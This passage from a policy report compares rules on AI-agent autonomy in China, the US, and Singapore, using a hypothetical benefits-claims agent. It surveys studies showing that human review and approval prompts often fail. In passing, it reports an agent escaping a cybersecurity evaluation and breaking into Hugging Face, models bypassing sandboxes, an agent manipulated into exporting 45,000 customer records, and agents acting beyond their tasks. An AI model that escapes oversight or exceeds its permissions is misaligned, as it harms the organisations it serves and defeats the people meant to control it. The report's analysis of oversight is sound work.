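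The humanlike-AI measures, by comparison, are binding. They require providers to carry out security assessments and forbid them to encourage addiction or offer minors virtual intimate relationships. Shortly before the measures took effect, Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling customised humanlike agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps. However, the measures concern emotional dependence and have little bearing on an agent that processes claims.

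Binding rules on agents are more likely to arrive through technical standards. In China a mandatory national standard has legal force, unlike a recommended one. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported in July that the authorities had approved a project to develop a mandatory standard for agents. Drafting had begun by September, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which quotes Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI as saying the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

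A separate proposal, which China's cybersecurity standards committee discussed in spring 2026, suggests how strict the standards might be. *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by SESEC, Europe's standards expert in China, summarises the proposal, which covers how agents process data. The proposal would require stronger controls in high-impact settings, which include state authorities, with verification by two people "where necessary". A benefits office is a state authority, so on a strict reading two caseworkers would have to check the agent's work on a claim. The AI Act requires verification by two people only for remote biometric identification. But "where necessary" could be interpreted less strictly, and the proposal could change a great deal before adoption.

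Reed Smith's *Hong Kong’s new Guidance on protecting personal data privacy* notes that a draft AI law is before the National People's Congress and describes the mainland's rules as "trending towards mandatory filing and registration". Hong Kong chose non-binding guidance in August 2026, although its security checklist draws on guidelines that the mainland's standards committee had published a month earlier. In its new five-year plan, the mainland promises specific rules for agents and standards for identifying them. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* points out that the plan does not yet prescribe how to establish an agent's authority to act for a user. The Opinions do not prescribe this either.

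Twenty organisations, including a state-backed research academy, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a self-regulation pact on 4 November 2026. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), they promised to monitor agents while they run, to cut them off when they behave abnormally, and to leave users final control over "important matters", which the companies will presumably define themselves.

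### Does China want less autonomy or more?

China's government wants clear limits on agents, but it also wants them widely adopted. It aims to raise the adoption of agents and new smart devices from 40% in 2025 to above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, although the plan does not explain how it calculates the combined figure. Geopolitechs summarises the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". A regulator under pressure to meet these targets has a reason to classify as many decisions as possible as ones that agents may take alone.

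Many Chinese experts would answer that this is safe enough, because people can always impose hard limits from outside through computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown. They would control what an agent can do and worry less about its autonomy. This argument is reasonable for an agent that stays inside its permissions but weaker for one that can get around them, a possibility Chinese officials have begun to take seriously. In September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, warned of frontier models that bypass sandboxes (closed test environments) and attack real systems outside. Hard limits would also do little for the claimant, since an agent can wrongly refuse her claim without exceeding any permission.

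### What federal guidance exists in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on AI agents, but existing laws apply to what agents do. A bank's agent must follow money-laundering rules, a hospital's agent must respect medical privacy, and a shop's agent may not deceive customers. The White House also has rules for federal agencies' use of AI, and the standards institute NIST is working on voluntary standards for agents. For benefits, a constitutional rule matters more than anything written about AI. Since the Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), an agency has had to offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, and the rule applies whether an official or a computer made the decision.

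The NSA (2026) announced guidance on agentic AI on 30 April 2026, and CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, followed on 1 May. According to Forkast, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, still found "no known US government guidance specifically on agentic AI" that July. The finding probably reflects a narrower question, because the service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* is about attackers who use agents, while the April guidance is about organisations that adopt them. Forkast also overlooks China and Singapore when it claims that no major jurisdiction had issued guidance on agents by mid-2026.

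The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it concentrates on systems in which several agents work together, each with its own model, tools, memory and permissions. The guidance is voluntary and does not require anyone to notify a regulator.

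The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, and avoiding broad access to sensitive data and critical systems. They also recommend starting with low-risk tasks and extending the agent's role gradually. The benefits agency might first let its agent read claims and draft letters, with access to the income register only for the claim in hand. After some months without trouble, it could let the agent write to the case record, and later instruct small payments. An error in the early months would produce a bad draft that a caseworker can throw away, rather than a payment to the wrong account.

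The guidance also suggests that an organisation consider whether it needs an agent. For repetitive tasks, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that reducing or eliminating low-value processes may be less risky than using an agent. For example, if the benefits agency asks claimants for pay slips that repeat what the income register already shows, it could stop asking for them and would not need an agent to chase the missing ones.

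Most of this advice narrows an agent's scope of action, not its autonomy. The guidance is also about security, so an agency could follow it closely and still miss other mistakes. For example, an agent could misread the rule on student income and refuse a thousand students without leaking data or exceeding its access.

A June 2026 presidential order on testing frontier models does not fill this gap, because the testing would examine what a model can do before anyone builds a benefits agent on it. The order begins to set up a classified process for evaluating the models' cyber capabilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes that process as voluntary, contested and incomplete.

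### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has little binding federal law, but three states have passed laws on the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates.

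A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns about such dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

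New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. It also requires developers to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must register with the state, and registration is already open. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time. Unlike the other two laws, it requires large frontier developers to have an independent auditor check every year, starting in 2028, whether they keep their promises.

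SB 53 addresses autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition also includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The developer's published framework must cover internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. This matters for agents because a developer may use its most capable ones internally long before it sells them.

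But these provisions require developers to assess and disclose a danger, and they don't limit how autonomous an agent can be. A developer may let its agents run unattended, inside the company or for customers, if it has described how it manages the catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Several thousand wrongly refused claims would fall far below that threshold. The benefits agency has no duty under these laws because it has not trained a frontier model, and the same is probably true of the firm that sold it the agent.

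The laws could still limit autonomy indirectly. A large developer must follow its own framework, so if it promises there that a person will approve certain actions, the promise is enforceable. But the developer chooses whether to make that promise, and under SB 53 it can revise the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to promise less. In California, a separate liability statute covers harm from ordinary AI systems.

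### The attempts to displace state law

The federal government has tried to override these state laws without enacting much to replace them. Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally requires an act of Congress, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. Under the order, states that kept such laws risked losing some broadband funding. The order also called for a legislative proposal for a uniform national framework, which the White House published in March 2026.

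An executive order can't repeal a state statute. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following summer, so the threat evidently did not deter either state. It may have had more effect on states that were hesitating, but this effect is hard to measure.

The order also says that the legislative proposal should not displace state laws on child safety or on the states' own procurement and use of AI. Under the national framework the administration wants, a state could therefore still require a caseworker at its benefits agency to sign every rejection. The companies that train frontier models have much more to gain from pre-emption than the agency does.

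Congress had not passed a pre-emption law by the November 2026 elections. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Pre-emption could well return as a condition of that signature, with a federal safety law replacing the state ones. Whether that would weaken the rules depends on what the federal law contained. For now the state laws stand, and developers are preparing to comply with all three.

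### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has no binding rules specific to agents, but its advice on autonomy is more practical than anything in the Chinese or American documents. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises. IMDA's framework is the source of the four-level scale and the advice to enforce approvals through the system itself. It is meant for all organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, whether they build or buy them.

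Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises the framework's four parts. Organisations should assess the risks and limit an agent's powers before they deploy it, keep people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information and training to use it responsibly. The part on accountability comes closest to a rule on what an agent may do alone. IMDA advises organisations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve, especially for high-stakes actions or irreversible ones such as payments. An agency that followed this advice would keep its agent at level 4 for payments, and a rejection would presumably count as high-stakes.

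However, the organisation sets these boundaries itself and need not show them to any authority. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company that ignores the framework might find that choice hard to defend after an accident.

A voluntary framework has some advantages while the technology changes quickly. IMDA can revise its advice without waiting for a legislature, and a company can report what failed without admitting to an offence. Its weakness is that careful organisations are the most likely to follow it, while a benefits agency that most needs a checkpoint may have a backlog of claims and no time to design one. China's Opinions have the same weakness for now, but the mandatory standard could remove it. Singapore has announced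 no comparable standard.

| Instrument | Binding force | Trigger | Who must be told | Effect on an agent's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Implementation Opinions | Policy document without penalties; mandatory standard in drafting | Sensitive sector or key industry for filing, testing and recalls; self-assessment elsewhere | Users; regulators once filing rules exist | Calls for some decisions to stay with users but does not name them |
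| China's Personal Information Protection Law | Binding | Automated decision about a person | The person affected | Lets her refuse a significant decision that no human took part in |
| Allied cybersecurity guidance | Advice | An organisation adopts agents | Nobody | Mainly narrows the scope of action; suggests gradual adoption |
| California's SB 53 | Binding; up to $1 million per violation | Training a frontier model; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The public and the state; incidents within 15 days | No limit in use |
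| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027; up to $1 million for a first violation | Frontier developer above $500 million in revenue | The public and the state; incidents within 72 hours | No limit in use |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | Independent auditors, from 2028 | No limit in use |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary; general law still applies | An organisation deploys agents | Users, as a recommendation | Recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions |

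## When must a human review what an agent does, and does the review work?

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, sets out the White House's rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies' spending and management, issued the memorandum. It binds executive agencies, except in national security systems, but not a state's benefits office.

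M-25-21 requires safeguards for "high-impact" uses of AI, but it does not require a person to approve each action an AI system takes. An agency can avoid the safeguards by showing that its officials really make the decisions. It therefore matters whether officials can properly review an AI system's work, and recent experiments give reasons to doubt that they can.

### The principal-basis test

OMB considers a use of AI high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to housing, credit, employment and government services. OMB does not define "principal", but the word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one principal basis.

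OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, and federal hiring and dismissal. One item covers deciding requests for critical benefits, checking continued eligibility, detecting fraud and deciding penalties, which is nearly everything the benefits agent does. To rebut the presumption, an official must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons.

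OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But a footnote says AI can contribute to these decisions without being high-impact if its output is not actually a principal basis for them. Agencies that want to avoid the safeguards rely on this distinction.

### What high-impact status requires

An agency must follow seven minimum practices for a high-impact use. Before deployment, it tests the system against realistic outcomes and writes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency monitors the system, trains its operators, provides suitable human oversight, and collects feedback from users and the public. It also gives people a timely human review and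 a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

None of these practices explicitly requires human approval before an action takes effect. OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act too quickly to wait for a person. An AI agent handling federal benefits could therefore operate at level 5 if the agency could defend its oversight as suitable, although the hearing rule in *Goldberg v. Kelly* would still apply.

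The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. Pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and they are limited in scale and duration, but OMB sets no figure for either limit.

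Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop, a trade publication on federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. An agency may reclassify a use because its first classification was too cautious, but reclassifying is also the easiest way to comply. In its coverage of the government's 2025 inventory of AI uses, FedScoop also reported that agencies differed substantially in how they disclosed high-impact uses.

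### How the personnel office applies the test

On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, explained how it would apply the principal-basis test. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Kupor (2026) urges agencies to adopt AI throughout hiring and takes them through a three-step assessment. The memo gives OPM's views on hiring only, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict, but the memo's reasoning could apply to any decision an official makes with AI.

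The agency first checks whether the use is on the presumed list or meets the definition. Résumé screening is on the list, so the agency needs documented facts about its own workflow to overcome the presumption.

The next step is to determine what actually justifies the decision, an inquiry that Kupor calls "functional, not formal". In résumé screening, the AI's output is typically not a principal basis if the AI finds and summarises the relevant documents, and an authorised official then reviews the whole package, applies the requirement and justifies the result from the documents. The use is high-impact despite the nominal review if officials in practice approve the output without reviewing the underlying record, or if an official turns someone down by restating the AI's reasons without checking them.

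Finally, the agency considers whether the official can review the output independently. The output must identify the documents it is based on, and the official must be able to open them. The agency must establish accuracy through sampling and quality assurance, paying particular attention to results that would remove an applicant from consideration. OPM's model wording also commits the agency to reconsider its classification if audits show that the review does not work as documented.

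The memo is less clear about AI systems that score candidates. An official must review the whole package, but may check how the AI derived a score "in summary form". An official who certifies several hundred scores from summaries comes very close to merely ratifying them.

### Can an influential tool escape the safeguards?

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026) that the OPM guidance on AI in hiring was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he said agencies have often concluded that a tool is not high-impact if it does not directly make the decision, even when it significantly affects the outcome. For example, AI that assesses candidates, summarises their applications and makes recommendations will probably influence who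 gets the job, yet it may escape the minimum practices required for high-impact AI.

OPM says the official's independent review justifies the decision. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, OPM's chief information officer, gives the example of AI that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé. He argues that the job requirements and the résumé still determine the outcome, provided the official considers the whole package. He also thinks agencies have been too cautious, because an employee who tries AI risks accusations of misuse while others in the agency benefit from faster hiring. Gabe Menchaca of the Niskanen Center, a former OMB official, similarly said in Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026) that agencies have learned to wait for OPM's permission before they experiment.

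OPM is concerned with what justifies a decision and Anex-Ries with what influences it, and these can differ. Suppose the AI highlights nine lines of a résumé and misses a tenth that shows a qualifying year of experience. The official can justify rejecting the applicant with those nine lines alone, but the outcome still depends on the AI's omission. She would catch the mistake if she read the whole résumé, as OPM requires, but the more carefully she reads, the less time the AI saves. OPM wants to cut the average hiring time from 87 days to 80, so officials will be under pressure to read less.

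An agency that removes a use from the category also no longer has to follow OMB's testing and impact assessment practices, which could have revealed that the AI misses qualifying experience. OPM's sampling condition replaces some of this protection, but the agency has to sample well enough to find such errors.

### The benefits agent at level 1 and level 4

Suppose the benefits agency is federal. At level 1, the caseworker decides the claim and asks the agent to add up six months of pay slips. On OPM's reasoning, the agent's output is not a principal basis for the decision if she checks the total against the pay slips and applies the income limit herself. If she copies the total without checking it, and it puts the claimant over the limit, the agent's output has effectively determined the outcome.

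At level 4, the agent prepares a rejection and the caseworker accepts or refuses it. The use stays high-impact if she only reads the agent's reasons and signs. It could stop being high-impact if she opens the tenancy agreement and pay slips, applies the rules, and records her own conclusion with references to those documents. Two uses at the same autonomy level may therefore be classified differently, depending on how much of the case the caseworker assesses herself.

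The test works badly for claims that never reach a caseworker. If the agent asks for a document three times and then closes the claim as abandoned, there may be no proposed decision for anyone to review. OMB recognises that risks can arise when AI "silently declines to take an action". An agency that wanted to rely on independent review would have to send these closures to a caseworker too.

### How often reviewers follow wrong advice

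The argument that human review can give false reassurance predates AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) observed that many policies let governments use algorithms if a person oversees the final decision, although legislators had hardly examined whether that oversight works. He argued that if people cannot oversee algorithms as intended, such policies reduce scrutiny of the algorithms without fixing their flaws. OPM's distinction between independent review and ratification partly addresses this problem, because a signature alone is no longer enough, but it still depends on officials succeeding when they try to review independently.

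Automation bias makes effective review harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Staff in a benefits office may face similar extra effort if they can accept a result with one click but must write out new reasons to overturn it.

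The size of the bias varies a great deal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment on military decision-making in which 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did so in 3.9%. The experiment did not measure whether people noticed when the AI had missed something. In a summary of a claim file, omissions are a more likely problem than incorrect advice.

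Experts doing familiar work may also do better than paid online workers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that matched their jobs, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. An experienced caseworker should therefore catch more errors than a paid online worker, at least while she still decides some claims herself.

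In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing automated systems wears down the skills that oversight needs. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation. They also note that people agree with an AI's answer more often if they see it before forming their own. This is a problem for OPM, because an official who starts with the AI's summary has already seen its view of the case. Mitchell and colleagues recommend staff rotation, training to recognise fatigue, and deliberate friction in the software. An agency could also have caseworkers decide some claims before seeing the agent's result.

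### Approval fatigue

Agents add a problem because they can ask for approval dozens of times an hour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company measured the effect in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

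The study supported a product decision, since Anthropic was about to make the automated check its default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care what they approved. But people also seem inattentive in real use, since users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though they may do so for many reasons besides having found an error.

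People also approve questionable actions in short sessions, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to allow or refuse every action allowed 96 of the 238 out-of-task actions, or 40%. Some of these actions may have been welcome, since nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but the share is still about 32% without that call.

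Yan also tested two ways of prompting people less often. One group saw prompts only for actions a model had flagged, about ten a day, and approved 46% of the out-of-task actions. Another group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-task actions that reached them. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful, and participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

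Other studies also find that reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its output, but often did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that displayed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An agency should therefore not accept a reviewer's confidence, or a record that she opened the file, as proof that review works. It could insert known errors and count how many she catches.

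Incident reports show what happens outside the laboratory, though they cannot show how often review succeeds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the effect, for example because it displayed a command but not which files the command would change. (Some reports involved both problems.)

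The lack of an approval step can also cause harm. In 60 of the 695 incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), nobody could intervene in time. In one, someone used a request that looked like routine administration to get a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. Nobody had to approve the export, and the system logged it only after the data had left. An approval step might have stopped it, although a tired reviewer might well have approved the request.

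### What review costs

Review also takes staff that agencies may not have. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that his department no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop. He would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges, a strong risk management framework and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop, citing the security threat from AI. Rojas works in IT security, so his remark is weak evidence about benefit decisions, but a benefits office with a backlog faces the same shortage of staff.

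Suppose the benefits agent prepares 2,000 decisions a day and caseworkers spend three minutes reviewing each one. The reviews would take 100 hours a day, which would fill the 7.5-hour workdays of more than 13 caseworkers. If 3% of the decisions are wrong and the caseworkers catch half of those 60 errors, 30 wrong decisions still go out every day. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's study, about 52 would go out. These figures are illustrative and assume that caseworkers never change a correct decision into a wrong one.

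Three minutes is hardly enough for a reviewer to open the pay slips, check the household and write an independent conclusion. At fifteen minutes per claim, the agency would need 500 hours of review a day, and the agent might no longer save any work.

### Sampling and selective approval

One alternative is to review a random sample thoroughly. If caseworkers spent half an hour on each of 100 decisions a day, the reviews would take only 50 hours of staff time daily. After 20 working days they would have checked 2,000 decisions and, if they caught every error, found about 60. They could then estimate the true error rate at roughly 2.3% to 3.7%, which is precise enough to detect a serious deterioration. The sample could also reveal a pattern, such as the agent misreading the rule on student income, that individual reviewers each see only once.

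But sampling prevents few individual mistakes. On the same assumptions, caseworkers would correct about three errors a day and miss 57, almost twice as many as they would miss by hurriedly reviewing every case. The agency would have to reopen similar past cases whenever the sample showed a pattern of errors, and claimants would need a quick way to appeal. Sampling therefore suits decisions that the agency can correct before they do much damage.

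Another option, close to IMDA's advice, is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), several agent platforms already let people review a plan before the agent starts, modify a proposed action, or redirect the agent partway through, instead of only approving or rejecting actions. The agents on these platforms also flag irreversible actions.

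To apply this, the benefits agency would have to decide which decisions are hard to undo. It can reverse a rejection more easily than it can recover a payment, but the claimant may lose her home before it does. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 daily decisions are rejections. If caseworkers review only those, the same 100 hours gives them fifteen minutes for each. If errors are spread evenly, 12 of the rejections are wrong. Caseworkers who catch three quarters of those would miss three, compared with six under the three-minute review. But all 48 wrong decisions to pay would go out unchecked, twice as many as the three-minute review would miss. The choice depends on how the agency weighs a wrongful refusal against a wrongful payment.

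An automated check could cover the payments without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. However, a misapplied benefit rule may not be recognisable from the text, unlike the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. If the checking model misreads the rule in the same way as the agent, it will approve the mistake every time.

### The authority ladder

Agencies can also rely less on review by limiting what an agent can reach. In FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist who advises organisations on adopting AI, proposed an "authority ladder" to set such limits. He cites an agent that escaped a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 actions over several days, faster than any caseworker or engineer could approve them.

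| Rung | What the AI may do | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Read approved information and propose outputs; a person acts | Ordinary privacy, accuracy and human-review controls |
| Bounded | Take reversible actions in a tightly scoped environment | Short-lived credentials, minimal access, full logs, approval thresholds |
| Consequential | Change important records, communicate externally without review, or make decisions with legal or financial effects | Independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, rapid withdrawal of credentials, tested incident response |

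Each agent would come with an authority statement listing its credentials, its data and network access, and the actions it may take without approval. Contracting officers and chief information officers would have to approve any expansion of that authority, much as they approve access to sensitive systems.

The benefits agent would be advisory while it only drafts decisions, bounded when it saves drafts in the case record, and consequential once it can pay or reject claims. Like the allied security guidance, the ladder protects better against excessive access than against wrong decisions. An agent that drafts unjustified rejections for a caseworker to sign is still classed as advisory, the lowest level, where the main safeguard is the caseworker's review.

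## How do civilian government contracts limit or widen what an agent may do?

When an agency buys an agent, the supplier controls much of how it works, including what it logs, where it can stop for approval and which outside services it calls. The agency can set conditions on all of this in the purchase contract. A contract can also remove limits, for example by barring the supplier from enforcing its own rules on how customers use the agent. The main American example is an AI clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. GSA published two drafts in 2026 before issuing the version that took effect in October. The first draft would have given agencies much more freedom to let an agent act alone.

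### Why a purchase condition can act faster than a law

A purchase condition binds a supplier because the supplier signed the contract, so no legislature has to vote on it. The buyer can enforce it by ending the contract. GSA published the first draft of its clause on 6 March 2026, and contracting officers had to start using it on 19 October, a little over seven months later. The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to public benefits more than three years after the Act entered into force.

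GSA moved quickly by using a class deviation, a standing departure from an agency's purchasing regulation that takes effect without formal rulemaking. Under the procedure in Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, contracting officers may use new wording immediately and must use it from a set date. The wording stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. GovWin's *Is the FAR Overhaul Creating Contractor Compliance Traps?* reports that the lawyer Sam Finnerty criticized this "adopt first, finalize later" approach because it could turn the later public consultation into a rubber stamp. The criticism is weaker here because GSA took two rounds of comments before it issued the AI clause. But a later administration could withdraw the clause just as quickly.

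Purchase conditions can also bind a model developer that has never dealt with the agency, through flowdown terms, which the main contractor must pass on to its suppliers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that the June draft covered developers, operators and integrators outside the main contract. State and local offices can also use some GSA contracts, including the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported in August 2025 that GSA had added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule.

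The most ambitious claim about government purchasing power is that it changes the products sold to everyone. In 1993 President Clinton directed federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for low power use. Manufacturers soon built the feature into most of their machines, presumably because making two versions would have cost more.

This argument is weaker for AI, because a supplier can give the government its own filters, logs and permissions at little cost and without changing the product for other customers. For example, OpenAI announced a separate ChatGPT Gov for American agencies in January 2025. Conditions that affect how a company trains its model are more likely to reach other customers, since training a frontier model twice is expensive. An audit trail might also spread, because banks and hospitals want one too. A ban on refusals would more likely stay in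 the government version.

A supplier can also decline the contract. GSA's clause covers only purchases made through GSA, including orders that other agencies place under its schedule contracts, so an agency that buys an agent under its own contract can leave the clause out.

### The policies behind the clause

GSA was carrying out two White House policies. OMB issued M-25-22, its memorandum on buying AI, in April 2025 alongside M-25-21. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* traces the clause's ban on training models with government data to M-25-22. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) links the terms on exporting data to the memorandum's policy against vendor lock-in, where a customer cannot afford to leave a supplier. M-25-22 also favours American AI. An agency that can take its data elsewhere can more easily switch off an agent that performs badly, though none of these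 provisions sets an autonomy level.

The other policy is President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI", which lets agencies buy only large language models (LLMs) that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A supplier that breaks them and loses the contract must pay for the removal of its system. In its December 2025 guidance, M-26-04, OMB told agencies to write the principles into contracts and to collect documents from suppliers, including each product's acceptable use policy. For an agent, the acceptable use policy matters more than the principles, because it may specify which actions need a person's approval. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and GSA published its first draft five days before that deadline.

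The principles concern the content of a model's answers. They would hardly affect whether the benefits agent may reject a claim by itself.

### Three versions of the clause

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first draft with the June draft paragraph by paragraph. The fullest accounts of the final clause are FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

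| Term | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June | Class deviation effective 19 October | Effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Supplier provides a means to oversee, intervene and trace | Kept | Kept, limited to "commercially reasonable" means for the contracted use | Makes low autonomy possible but does not require it |
| Summary of agentic steps | Actions, decision points, choice of model, sources | Summary of reasoning from input to output, open to audit | Summary of the steps the system records, not its internal reasoning | Helps people monitor the agent and review its work |
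| Licence | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Purposes and scope defined in the contract or order | Licence to use the LLM; no reported return of the March wording | March wording widens autonomy and scope of action |
| Refusals based on the vendor's policies | Banned | Ban removed | No reported return of the ban | Ban widens autonomy and scope of action |
| Notice of weaker guardrails | Within seven days of identifying the change | Seven days, or as soon as practicable in an emergency | Within seven days; separate rules for emergencies | Gives the agency a reason to lower autonomy |
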